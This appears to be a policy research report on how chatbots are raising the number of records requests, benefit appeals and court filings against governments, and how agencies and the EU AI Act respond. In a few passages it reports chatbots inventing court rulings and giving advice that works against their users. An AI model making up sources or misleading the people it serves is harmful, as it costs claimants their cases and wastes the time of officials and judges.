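The complaints of small offices are plausible. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025. Chautauqua County, New York, blames AI for a doubling of requests, and its law department asked for another paralegal at a cost of $105,982, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). In a town with one clerk, even one request a month from each of several companies takes time away from residents.

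The federal case is weaker, because the government caused much of the problem itself. New requests per full-time staff member rose by a third, from about 267 in 2024 to 354 in 2025. With the same staffing, the figure would have been 303, so the loss of staff accounts for more than half of the rise. The Department of Education, where Cuillier found so much AI writing, lost 54% of its FOIA staff and now takes an average of 171 days to answer a simple request. One survey respondent said that their agency had received no requests since February 2025 because it had laid off the team that took them in.

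In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, Michele Kimball accepts that automated requests add to the workload but attributes the delays to a lack of staff, money and technology. A ban on AI-written requests would not fix those shortages. It would also be hard to enforce, since half of the federal staff surveyed didn't know whether they had ever received one.

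### Whom the limits would catch

Transparency groups worry that rules written for bulk AI requests will also burden journalists, researchers and immigration lawyers. The worry is reasonable, because the plate-reader investigations relied on sending similar requests to many police departments and loading very large files into databases. An Indiana official could refuse such requests as data scraping. An immigration lawyer who asks for dozens of clients' files in nearly identical words could look like a bot to staff who treat repeated wording as a sign of AI.

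British agencies could refuse requests from some of the same people, because the ICO's possible grounds for refusal include a group using AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign. But agencies must meet a high standard to refuse a request as vexatious in Britain, and they seldom try. Cuillier and colleagues found that central government refuses 3% of requests on this ground and local government 0.16%. Officials who only need to suspect a requester have much less reason to hold back. California's agencies could already refuse unduly burdensome requests, and David Snyder, director of the First Amendment Coalition, argued for using that power and leaving the law as it was.

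Fees are the most tempting limit and need the most care. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor at Ohio State University, estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of their costs from commercial requesters. Across the federal government, fees covered 0.38% of the cost of handling requests in 2025. Charging a company that resells records is fair and might make it ask for less. But Cuillier cites several studies in which simply having a fee deterred people, so charging everyone would discourage the individuals who can now make requests because of chatbots. Charging more only for commercial use avoids this, although it would give companies a reason to file through individuals. Indiana bases its fee on where requesters live, which has little to do with why they want the records.

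### Publishing records in advance

Kwoka would rather have agencies post commonly requested information before anyone asks. In the British survey, 87% of records officers supported this, more than for any other solution, compared with 61% for fees. It could work especially well for requests from the sales-lead companies. If they mostly want to know what governments buy and when contracts end, a town could publish its purchasing records once and send every company the same link.

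Posting records online helps federal agencies much less, because so many of their requests come from people who want their own files, which DHS, for example, can't publish. Federal FOIA offices posted 115% more documents in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of overdue requests still rose by 27%. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* recommends that agencies hire more staff, pair them with technologists and use AI to answer immigrants' and veterans' requests for their own files faster, which would also free staff to handle other requests.

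Advance publication also lets the agency choose which records to release, and an agency won't volunteer the error rate of a fraud model that it has refused to disclose. American law partly addresses this by requiring federal agencies to post any releasable record that people have requested three or more times. A similar British rule would have covered the privacy assessment of the welfare ministry's Advances model, which three people obtained separately.

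## AI-written appeals and court claims against state decisions

Chatbots also help people contest decisions directly, such as a refused benefit or a tax valuation. The person usually files an objection with the agency first and can then go to a tribunal or court. Both steps involve legal writing, which has kept many people from trying. If a government algorithm wrongly refused someone a benefit, an appeal may help them more than a records request, because they receive the money if it succeeds.

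### What a chatbot can take over

Moynihan, Herd and Harvey divided administrative burden into three kinds in 2015. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, matched each kind with what AI tools can do. Applied to an appeal, the match looks roughly like this:

| Burden | What it costs the person | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning costs | Finding out that an appeal is possible, which rule the agency applied and whether it fits the case | Explain the letter and the rules in plain language and compare them with the person's situation |
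| Compliance costs | Writing the appeal, collecting documents, using confusing websites, meeting deadlines | Draft the text, organise the documents and send reminders; an AI agent could also fill in the web forms |
| Psychological costs | Explaining everything again to each new official, waiting without news, coping with rejections | Remember the whole case, ask for updates and write the follow-up letters |

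Chatbots already do the writing well. They help less with evidence, because a chatbot can't produce a doctor's report that nobody has written.

People tend to make more requests when the burden of making them is lower. When Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33%. Some governments knowingly keep burdens high. Britain's welfare ministry bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helps more eligible people claim, the budget will be too small even if every claim is correct.

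### Eighty-four surges blamed on AI

Schmitz and colleagues call a surge in requests "agentic flooding" only if AI agents cause it and it substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, because most chatbots can now search the web.

They looked for examples in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to transport. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then collected evidence on most of these services and reviewed it, and one of the researchers made the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

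- AI could plausibly make this particular service cheaper to use, for example by writing a complaint that people can submit online.
- An official statement or another good source described a change in demand that fitted this explanation. A rising graph was not enough.
- The government body itself, or a reputable source such as an established newspaper, had blamed the change on AI.

Only 84 cases, fewer than one in 20, met all three conditions. They came from 11 countries. Most of the others failed the third condition. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services made up the largest group, with 19 cases, followed by complaints to regulators with 10 and benefits with 9. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42.

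In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write text and did the other steps by hand. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents working through government websites on their own. Officials might not notice such agents, though, because a short form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, while a chatbot's prose is often recognisable in a long letter.

Schmitz and colleagues warn that their data can't show that AI caused any of these surges, or how common flooding is. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT existed. They still think the pattern is hard to dismiss, since so many separate bodies would have to be wrong about AI. That argument is weakened by the fact that officials read the same news, and an agency that has lost staff or made harsher decisions may prefer to blame chatbots.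 The 84 cases are good evidence that officials in many countries believe AI is adding to their work.

Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on public services so far as moderate and think acute collapse is unlikely. Their study doesn't support some of the more alarmed coverage, such as Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*, which opens with a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity.

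British public bodies raised similar concerns in November 2026. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes caseworkers handling more and longer complaints, some reportedly 200 pages, with no extra budget. These examples don't show how long the typical complaint has become.

### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors that may predict flooding. Five concern how likely it is: how capable AI agents are, how many people can use them, how easily an agent can operate the service's website, how much effort a request used to take, and how much the person stands to gain. The other eight concern how much damage a surge would do, including how flexibly the service can handle extra work, whether the law requires staff to process every request, whether the budget is based on many people not claiming, and what each successful request costs.

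The researchers expect the most trouble where a successful request is worth money and the difficulty of applying used to limit the number of requests, as with tax returns and court claims. This is a reasonable guess based on past surges, but they haven't tested whether the factors predict anything or scored their own 84 cases.

### Germany's social courts

German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, fit this description closely. Claimants don't pay a court fee or need a lawyer, they can write as much as they like, and the judges must consider all of it. Specialist lawyers are also scarce. Germany has 1,619 in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to a paper published by the Bundestag (2026).

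Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 and largely blamed AI, according to a Legal Tribune Online report cited by Schmitz and colleagues. The increases were smaller across whole states. Hesse's seven social courts received almost 20% more cases (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026), while cases rose by 15.6% in Berlin and about 9% in Brandenburg (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg, 2026). In North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, new suits rose by 9.3%. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that they were still 26% below their 2018 level, which was reached without chatbots.

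The growth sped up in 2026. From January to July, people filed 31% more objections against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, than a year earlier. They also filed 19% more suits and 125% more urgent applications for a quick provisional court order. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes these figures from three organisations that advise or represent claimants.

The president of the Federal Social Court blames AI for the urgent cases. In the interview *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), she complained of AI-written pleadings that lead nowhere and warned that they could block the courts. The claimants' organisations blame the jobcentres, which they say now make much harsher decisions. Germany has also replaced its main benefit with a stricter one, and taz (2026) describes a father who stopped getting money for his children under the new rules. Both explanations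 could be right, because a harsher decision gives someone a reason to go to court and a chatbot makes it easier. Harsher decisions probably matter a lot for urgent applications, because these make most sense for people whose payments have stopped.

Judges can't tell how many filings AI wrote. According to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026), judges there suspect AI use in many welfare cases brought without a lawyer, but the filings aren't labelled. Germany's federal government told parliament that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings.

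The strain also varies. In Duisburg, the court's president linked a jump in urgent cases to AI, but Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* shows that the backlog grew by only 4.4% and that the average length of a suit fell to 13.65 months. Across North Rhine-Westphalia, the courts closed 5% fewer suits in 2025 than in 2024. If they had closed as many as in 2024, their backlog would hardly have grown. Longer filings may be one reason they closed fewer, but the statistics don't give a cause.

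### Self-represented litigants in American federal courts

The United States has better data on people who sue without a lawyer, known as self-represented or pro se litigants. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. About 11% of cases had a self-represented party from 2005 to 2022, compared with 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 up to May.

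Almost all of the growth came from people who brought cases, rather than people who were sued. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. Little changed in patent and securities cases, which need experts and long preparation. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged 1 of 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, so the 18% isn't an estimate for self-represented people.

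Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy's paper can't prove AI is behind the rise in self-represented filings. Shah and Levy say the same in their introduction, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Tashea, a critic quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, suggests economic hardship as another cause, because self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. But *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) shows that the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, which includes the recession. The recent rise is several times larger. AI is the most likely main cause, though nobody has measured how much of the growth it explains.

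Most of this growth has little to do with benefit refusals. In federal court reviews of decisions by the Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits, the self-represented share fell from an average of 6.4% to 4.0%. Representatives whose fees are capped by law handle most of those claims. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share fell in immigration cases too. Shah and Levy's conclusion nevertheless lists immigration and benefit appeals among the areas with the largest increases. For benefits, this conflicts with their own analysis, since they class Social Security reviews as complex cases, where the self-represented share barely moved.

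People seem to turn to chatbots where a lawyer is expensive or hard to find. That would explain why German benefit claimants use them and Americans appealing to federal court over disability benefits mostly don't. These court records don't cover earlier appeals within an agency, so we can't tell from them how often people use chatbots at that stage.

### Whether AI-written appeals succeed more often

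Nobody appears to have measured whether AI helps people win benefit or immigration appeals. Schmitz and colleagues note there is no evidence that it improves the chances of success in the German suits. The closest study, by Cohen-Sasson, covers self-represented complaints in American civil rights cases and a mix of other cases under federal laws.

Cohen-Sasson couldn't see who had used a chatbot, so the study scored complaints on three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, certain favourite words and a varied vocabulary. It then compared high-scoring complaints with the rest, leaving out those written on the courts' standard forms:

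| Finished cases | AI-flagged | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, where the record shows a clear winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The AI-flagged complaints cited more law than the others, about 6 references per 1,000 words compared with 4.4, but did worse. The difference in wins means little, because it compares 3 wins in 47 cases with 28 in 333. The difference in dismissals is statistically solid, but it doesn't show that chatbots damaged anyone's case. People who would never have sued without a chatbot may have weaker cases. The study could count only finished cases, and weak cases finish sooner. Some of the complaints that weren't flagged were probably written with AI too.

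Shah and Levy found roughly the same mix of outcomes as before among all self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Courts dismissed 63%, compared with 60% earlier, and 23% settled, compared with 20%. Clear wins stayed under 1%. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. A chatbot can therefore help more people get a settlement even if it doesn't improve anyone's odds.

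American lawsuits are a poor guide to benefit appeals, though, because before AI, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. In Germany, about a quarter to a third of the objections that jobcentres dealt with in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did a third of suits. The agency's errors or omissions were the deciding factor in 51% of the successful objections. People filed around half a million objections that year, so jobcentres probably corrected well over 100,000 decisions. If the 31% rise in 2026 lasted a full year and the extra objections succeeded as often, there would be about 40,000 to 50,000 more corrections.

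AI-written claims may succeed less often. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024 and 26.3% in 2022, according to Medienservice Sachsen. Weaker claims written with chatbots could explain the decline, but it is small and much of it happened before 2025. The 2025 figure also leaves out 1,403 suits that ended when the agency gave in.

### Invented rulings and unhelpful advice

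Invented rulings appear in court filings as well as in records requests. *Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI Dokumente* (Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, 2026) reports that a running count of court cases with such AI errors had passed 1,300 by April 2026. The count includes filings by lawyers. It doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-written filings contained no such error. No figure seems to exist for benefit or immigration appeals.

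Even one invented source takes time to deal with. TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026) describes a Dutch case in which officials and judges had to spend a long time rebutting arguments whose sources ChatGPT had probably made up. NRV (2026), a judges' association, points out that German judges must also check AI-written arguments carefully, which can make everyone wait longer.

NRV's other complaints matter more for claimants. Its judges see chatbots give advice that works against their users, and see people ignore the court's requests. A claimant who answers a request for bank statements with ten more pages of legal argument could lose a case they would have won by sending the statements. Benefit disputes often depend on facts such as income or who lives in the household, so a chatbot that asked for those facts first would be more useful than one that looked for precedents.

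### How governments respond

In 56% of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, governments had responded explicitly to the surge, mostly with small measures such as guidance on using AI. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, for instance to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 they made requests harder to submit, and in 13 they made small changes to the service.

The researchers say governments can reduce demand with fees, limits per person, in-person appointments or smaller entitlements, or increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or using AI to process requests. Reducing demand is much quicker, so the researchers expect it to become the default, although it mainly deters poorer people and those who are less used to computers. They recommend that governments check now which services are exposed, connect those services to digital identity systems and find out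 which responses are legal. Digital identity would let an agency limit requests per person. That could help with records requests, where a few senders account for much of the volume, but it does little for appeals when thousands of people each contest one refusal.

Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) says that Saxony's justice minister is weighing a fee for suits in the social courts, where some complaints run to 300 pages. In November 2026, the justice ministers of the German states called for action on AI-written urgent applications, and taz reports that a "protective fee" is possible. In Hessisches Justizministerium's *Das Phänomen des Vielklägers* (2023), the ministers had suggested a narrower fee, only for people who file large numbers of suits. NRV would instead give people an easy, assisted way to file online.

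### An example with 10,000 refusals

The choice between these measures depends on how many wrong decisions each one corrects. In a hypothetical agency, staff refuse 10,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. Before chatbots, one in ten refused people appealed, whether their refusal was right or wrong, so the agency received 1,000 appeals, 200 of them justified. Its caseworkers had 2,000 hours a year for appeals, spent two hours on each and always reached the right answer, so they corrected all 200 wrong refusals that were appealed.

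With chatbots, the appeal rate rises fourfold, to 40%. The agency now receives 4,000 appeals, of which 800 are justified. The letters are longer, so each takes two and a half hours, and the caseworkers can decide only 800 in the same 2,000 hours. If they take appeals in random order, a fifth of those 800 are justified, and they correct 160 wrong decisions, 40 fewer than before. While there is a queue,

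wrong decisions corrected = (hours available / hours per appeal) × share of appeals that are justified.

Because the letters were longer, 40 fewer people got a correction that year. The extra appeals created the queue, but if only the number of appeals had risen, caseworkers would still have decided 1,000 at two hours each and corrected 200.

The table compares possible responses. The first fee deters half of all appellants, whether or not their appeals are justified. The second deters 40% of people with justified appeals and 60% of the rest, while the third deters 60% of people with justified appeals and 40% of the rest.

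| | Appeals (justified) | Hours per appeal | Decided | Wrong decisions corrected | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 1,000 (200) | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 0 |
| Chatbots, no response | 4,000 (800) | 2.5 | 800 | 160 | 3,200 |
| Fee that deters everyone equally | 2,000 (400) | 2.5 | 800 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Fee that mostly deters weak appeals | 1,760 (480) | 2.5 | 800 | 218 | 960 |
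| Fee that mostly deters justified appeals | 2,240 (320) | 2.5 | 800 | 114 | 1,440 |
| Length limit | 4,000 (800) | 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 25% more staff | 4,000 (800) | 2.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Five times the staff | 4,000 (800) | 2.5 | 4,000 | 800 | 0 |

A fee that deters everyone equally corrects no more wrong decisions than doing nothing. If it deters half of appellants, the queue gets shorter, but half of the people with justified appeals also give up. To clear the queue, it would have to deter four appellants in five. A fee helps only if people with weak cases are more likely to drop out, which could happen if the agency refunds it to those who win. For benefits the opposite seems likelier, because someone whose payments the agency has wrongly stopped may not have the money to pay a fee upfront.

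A length limit has the same effect as hiring 25% more staff and costs almost nothing. But it could exclude the one fact that would have decided a complicated case. If more than a fifth of justified appeals failed for this reason, staff would correct fewer wrong decisions than the 160 they correct without a limit. An online form that asks for the disputed fact and the proof, similar to what NRV suggests, should avoid most of these failures. If the form cut the time per appeal to one hour, the same staff would decide 2,000 appeals and correct 400 wrong decisions.

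Only a large increase in staff would get every appeal decided. Each correction takes 12.5 hours, because caseworkers spend 2.5 hours on each appeal and read five to find one that is justified. At €50 an hour that is €625, probably less than a wrongly refused person would lose over a year. Still, going from 2,000 hours to 10,000 is a lot to ask of a finance ministry. Combining more staff with the one-hour form is more realistic, since twice the original staff could then decide all 4,000 appeals.

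Actual hours are less fixed than those in the table. American federal courts took on far more self-represented cases without taking longer over them. Caseworkers under pressure may also hurry and get more appeals wrong, or let software repeat the original check, as happened in South Africa's grant appeals. Either would reduce the number of corrections in every row.

Even the agency with five times the staff leaves 1,200 wrong refusals uncorrected, because the people affected never appealed. It could reach them by recording why successful appeals succeed. If half of the wrong refusals came from one outdated database, about 80 of the 160 corrections in the worst-staffed version would trace back to it. Fixing that database and rechecking the refusals that relied on it would correct about 1,000 decisions at once.

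## Arguments that capable AI favours challengers, or the state

Chatbots have made appeals and records requests much easier to write, and agencies are starting to process them with AI tools. Commentators disagree about which side gains more. Some think outsiders mainly lacked the time and skill to read what governments already release, and that AI can make up for this. Others think outsiders lacked access to the data and the power to make an agency obey, and that AI meets the state's needs much better than theirs.

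### The case for challengers

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, argued in a post on 4 April 2026 (reprinted in the digest Fred Talks, 2026) that AI can help society hold governments accountable. He wrote that government accountability "has not been constrained by access" but "has been constrained by intelligence", meaning the ability to process large amounts of raw data and draw conclusions from it. A 4,000-page bill is legally public, but most people can't use it in practice. Governments have long made society "legible", for example by counting people, and Karpathy thinks AI lets society do the same to governments.

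His argument has three premises:

- Governments already publish enormous amounts of information about what they do.
- The cost of reading and analysing this information kept most people from using it, and AI removes much of that cost.
- Many more people will then do what only a few specialists could, and governments will become more accountable.

*AI and democracy* (2026), by the economist Lionel Page, describes two scenarios. In the hopeful one, citizens use AI agents to compare politicians' statements with the evidence and with their earlier statements. The Cicero Institute's *AI Could Lead to a Golden Era of Government Transparency* argues that generative AI is good at sorting information, which governments do badly. The institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded Palantir, which built ELITE.

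Karpathy's claim about access holds for most of his own examples, such as budgets, lobbying disclosures and council meetings, but it is much weaker for government algorithms. Rotterdam took a year to release its fraud model, and the British welfare ministry still withholds its own model's error rate. In Karpathy's defence, better reading can create access when one released file shows what to ask for next. This worked with the plate-reader logs because each town's file recorded searches by thousands of other police departments, but it doesn't work when a single ministry holds all the copies.

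The claim about cost is the strongest of the three. In *AI Makes the World More Legible*, Bhuvan describes extracting text from more than 10,000 pages of old Indian books with no technical background, and meeting a team that was turning state budgets into a public dataset. One objection is that models make things up, so people may believe they understand a document when they don't. Bhuvan answers that errors are becoming rarer and that a second model can check the first. A second model helps catch random errors, but both models can misread an ambiguous entry in the same way, so anyone making an accusation from the results still has to read the originals.

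More people will take part only if they can delegate the work. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall imagines AI delegates that watch school board meetings, claim benefits people never applied for and comment on proposed rules. In his own experiments, an AI system reproduced professional advice on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. An agency that knew this could word a notice so that residents' agents ignored it. Hall proposes testing such agents where little is at stake, which is sensible but may not show how they would perform against an official who wants to mislead them.

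Governments can also respond by disclosing less. Bhuvan expects this, citing the Trump administration's firing of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Flock's removal of details from its search logs fits the same pattern. Outsiders can notice when an agency stops publishing something, and sometimes sue over it, but a lawsuit is the kind of slow process that using AI to read records was supposed to avoid.

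### The case for the state

The pessimistic argument has four premises, although few writers defend all of them together:

- Outsiders mainly lack access, standing and enforcement, and AI provides none of these.
- States hold more data and can use AI on far more people.
- AI lets agencies act faster than courts can respond.
- Surveillance discourages people from challenging the state at all.

Outsiders can have poor access to information about how governments use AI. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises the American executive branch, reports that the FBI listed 50 uses of AI in its public inventory while its chief AI officer told a conference that it had 139. The gap doesn't prove that the FBI broke the rules, since the inventory leaves out some national security uses, but anyone who relied on the list would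 have missed 89 uses. On enforcement, Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* calls for ethical rules backed by law and enforced by independent inspectors.

The best objection is that outsiders have won access and enforcement without much AI, as Civio did over Spain's BOSCO program, and could win more cases if each cost less. This is a good reason to expect more lawsuits, but a language model would have done little to shorten Civio's seven-year request, because Civio spent most of that time waiting for officials and judges.

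The Revolving Door Project cites the administration's own count of 3,611 uses of AI across 41 departments and agencies in 2025. Many of these are harmless, so the count alone is weak evidence of the state's power. Data that agencies have collected but never read may matter more, because AI could read it. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, the American financial crime agency FinCEN receives about 4 million reports of suspicious transactions a year and reads almost none of them. Until now, that volume has protected most of the people in the reports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) made a similar point by imagining glasses that let anyone see through walls. Walls would no longer give people privacy, even if nobody broke into a house.

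Some writers doubt that agencies will use this capacity well. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), reject the idea that even very advanced AI could replace the people in a bureaucracy. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) argues that agencies with unchanged incentives may use AI to write better-looking justifications for the same decisions. But agencies that use AI badly can still exercise a lot of power. DOGE's staff used ChatGPT carelessly and still ended more than 1,400 humanities grants in three days.

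Broughel's point also counts against Karpathy. If an agency can generate a thorough-looking explanation for any decision, challengers will have more to read but may learn no more about the real reason. In a reply to Broughel, Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, accepts that agencies need the right incentives but is more hopeful about what AI could do for them.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, quoted by the Revolving Door Project, make the boldest academic version of the pessimistic case. They argue that AI wears down institutions because it is "the only tool" that encourages people to hand over language, relationships and accountability to machines. Robodebt is a counterexample for accountability, since the Australian government used simple arithmetic to avoid responsibility for years. The judge in the humanities case also held the government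 responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

### How speed affects the outcome

The argument about speed depends on how many people an agency wrongs before a court stops it:

people wronged = wrong decisions per day × (days to prepare the case + days in court).

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 people a day, and challengers need 200 days to prepare a case and 400 to win it in court. By then the agency has wrongly refused 30,000 people. If AI cuts the preparation to 20 days, the number falls to 21,000. If AI also lets the agency decide twice as many cases at the same error rate, it rises to 42,000. Even with the faster preparation, the total stays below 30,000 only if the agency speeds up by less than 43%, because AI doesn't shorten the 400 days in court.

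This result could change if an agency's AI made fewer mistakes than its staff, which would lower the number of people wronged however fast it worked. The courts could also change it, because judges can act before a full ruling, as they did with the humanities grants, and a ruling can reopen every past decision at once.

### Fear of surveillance

*AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*, by CIVICUS, a global alliance of campaign and community groups, makes the fullest case that state AI deters challengers. In a CIVICUS survey, 56% of respondents were concerned about AI surveillance online, 50% about surveillance in public places and 43% about predictive policing. In Brazil, a monitoring project had counted 535 facial recognition projects by April 2026, covering perhaps 97 million people. The country's data protection law exempts data processing for public safety.

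CIVICUS received 293 survey responses from its own members, who may be more worried than other groups. Their concern about surveillance also doesn't prove that anyone was watching them. But people who are afraid may stay away from a lawsuit whether or not their fear is justified, which matters most in immigration cases.

### Dependence on commercial models and short grants

Challengers rarely own the AI they use. CIVICUS lists reliance on corporate models, mostly American, among the risks for campaign groups, and Hall makes the same point about citizens: "We don't own our agents". He asks what would happen if someone told an agent to file a complaint against the company that built it. His example is hypothetical, but the company could change the agent's behaviour at any time without the user knowing.

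The state can also pressure the supplier. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House made a request to Anthropic about a model's release, although it had no specific legal authority to block a release. A former White House adviser called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy should have the keys*, adds that a handful of companies control the chips, cloud services and models together, so changing supplier may not make a group much more independent.

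Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main answer. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) warns that the United States is falling behind on them while closed models face more restrictions. Bhuvan replies that the best open models are less than a year behind, and that reading public documents doesn't require the best model anyway. The small open model that judged police stops almost as well as a commercial one supports this. Groups would probably still want the strongest commercial agents to write and run the code for a whole audit.

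AI can't easily replace long-term funding. Civio's case lasted longer than two consecutive three-year grants would have, and California's police archive lost its state funding after three years, although new files keep arriving. AI makes each page cheaper to read, but someone still has to maintain the software, chase overdue requests and be available when a case reaches a judge. Funders who assume AI has made audits cheap could worsen the funding problem by offering smaller grants.

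### Sensitive files in commercial models

Campaign groups also risk exposing the people they help. A legal charity that uploads an asylum seeker's file to a chatbot gives the chatbot's provider the person's address, family details and reasons for fleeing. Depending on the contract, the provider may store the file, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. An immigration agency that already buys addresses from data brokers would find such a file useful.

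The charity may already run this risk by keeping the same file with a commercial email or storage provider, but AI encourages staff to copy whole files into one more place, often through personal accounts. Replacing names with codes before uploading helps a little, although a rare nationality, a village and a date of arrival can still identify someone. Running an open model on the charity's own computers is safer, if the charity can afford them. The small classifier for California's police files showed that this is affordable for some tasks.

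### Whether the gains cancel out

When challengers and agencies exchange documents, their gains from AI probably largely cancel out. Requesters use chatbots to ask for more, agencies use software to redact more, and people on both sides have more text to check. When both sides depend on the same judges or caseworkers, using AI can even leave everyone worse off, as floods of filings from AI agents may already be doing in the social courts.

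In other cases, the state's gains from AI are less likely to offset those of its challengers. An agency can't take back a file it has already released, so outsiders can learn more from it as models improve. Outsiders can also choose which system to challenge, while an agency has to keep all of its systems lawful. With thousands of systems in use, faster searches could help outsiders find the weakest.

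The state also has an advantage over individuals, because it can score everyone on a benefit every month, while anyone scored wrongly has to notice the error and contest it alone. New systems also create new things to investigate. According to the philosophy blog Digressions & Impressions, bureaucracies make populations legible while producing new kinds of opacity. Outsiders may therefore read far more than before and still understand a smaller share of what the government does.

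### What the EU's AI Act would disclose

If access is the scarce thing, a law that requires disclosure could do more for challengers than a better model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public bodies use to decide who qualifies for benefits and many of those used in policing, migration and border control. Three of these duties would help outsiders:

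| Duty | Who must do what | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer enters the system in an EU database, and a public body registers that it uses it | A public entry with the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and its instructions, which must state its accuracy |
| Impact assessment | Before first use, a public body sets out whom the system could harm, how, and what staff will do about it | A summary in the database, while the regulator receives the results |
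| Notice and explanation | The body tells people that the system helps to make decisions about them, and explains an adverse decision on request | The affected person learns what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

Outsiders would no longer need tenders and job advertisements to discover most welfare systems. The instructions must state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

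But the exceptions cover much of what challengers most want to see. Police, migration and border systems go into a part of the database that the public can't open. The Act also doesn't cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have helped Civio with BOSCO. The right to an explanation applies to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and an agency could argue that picking someone for a fraud check doesn't have such effects. Governments can restrict that right by law, and each country decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies.

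A developer can also decide that its system isn't high-risk because it only does a minor or preparatory task, much as the Department of Homeland Security did with ELITE. The Act doesn't allow this for systems that profile people, and a developer that uses the exemption must still write down its reasons and register the system. In 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed dropping this registration. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept it in a shorter form, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

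### Why the EU postponed these duties

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). It delayed most duties for high-risk AI in areas such as welfare, policing and migration from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, but this matters little for most government algorithms. The registration and explanation requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so they are in practice delayed too.

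The Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the change. The technical standards that tell developers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and procedures for checking that they do. These delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, treats the change as part of a wider debate over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with protecting the public.

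These are good reasons to delay the technical requirements, because a developer can't easily prove that a model is accurate enough before anyone has settled how to measure accuracy. They are weaker reasons to delay the duties that help outsiders, because an agency doesn't need a standard to say that it uses a model and whom the model could harm. Dutch cities already do some of this in their public Algorithm Register. An agency's entry refers to the developer's, and its impact assessment draws on the developer's documents, but the EU could have asked agencies for a simple public list in the meantime.

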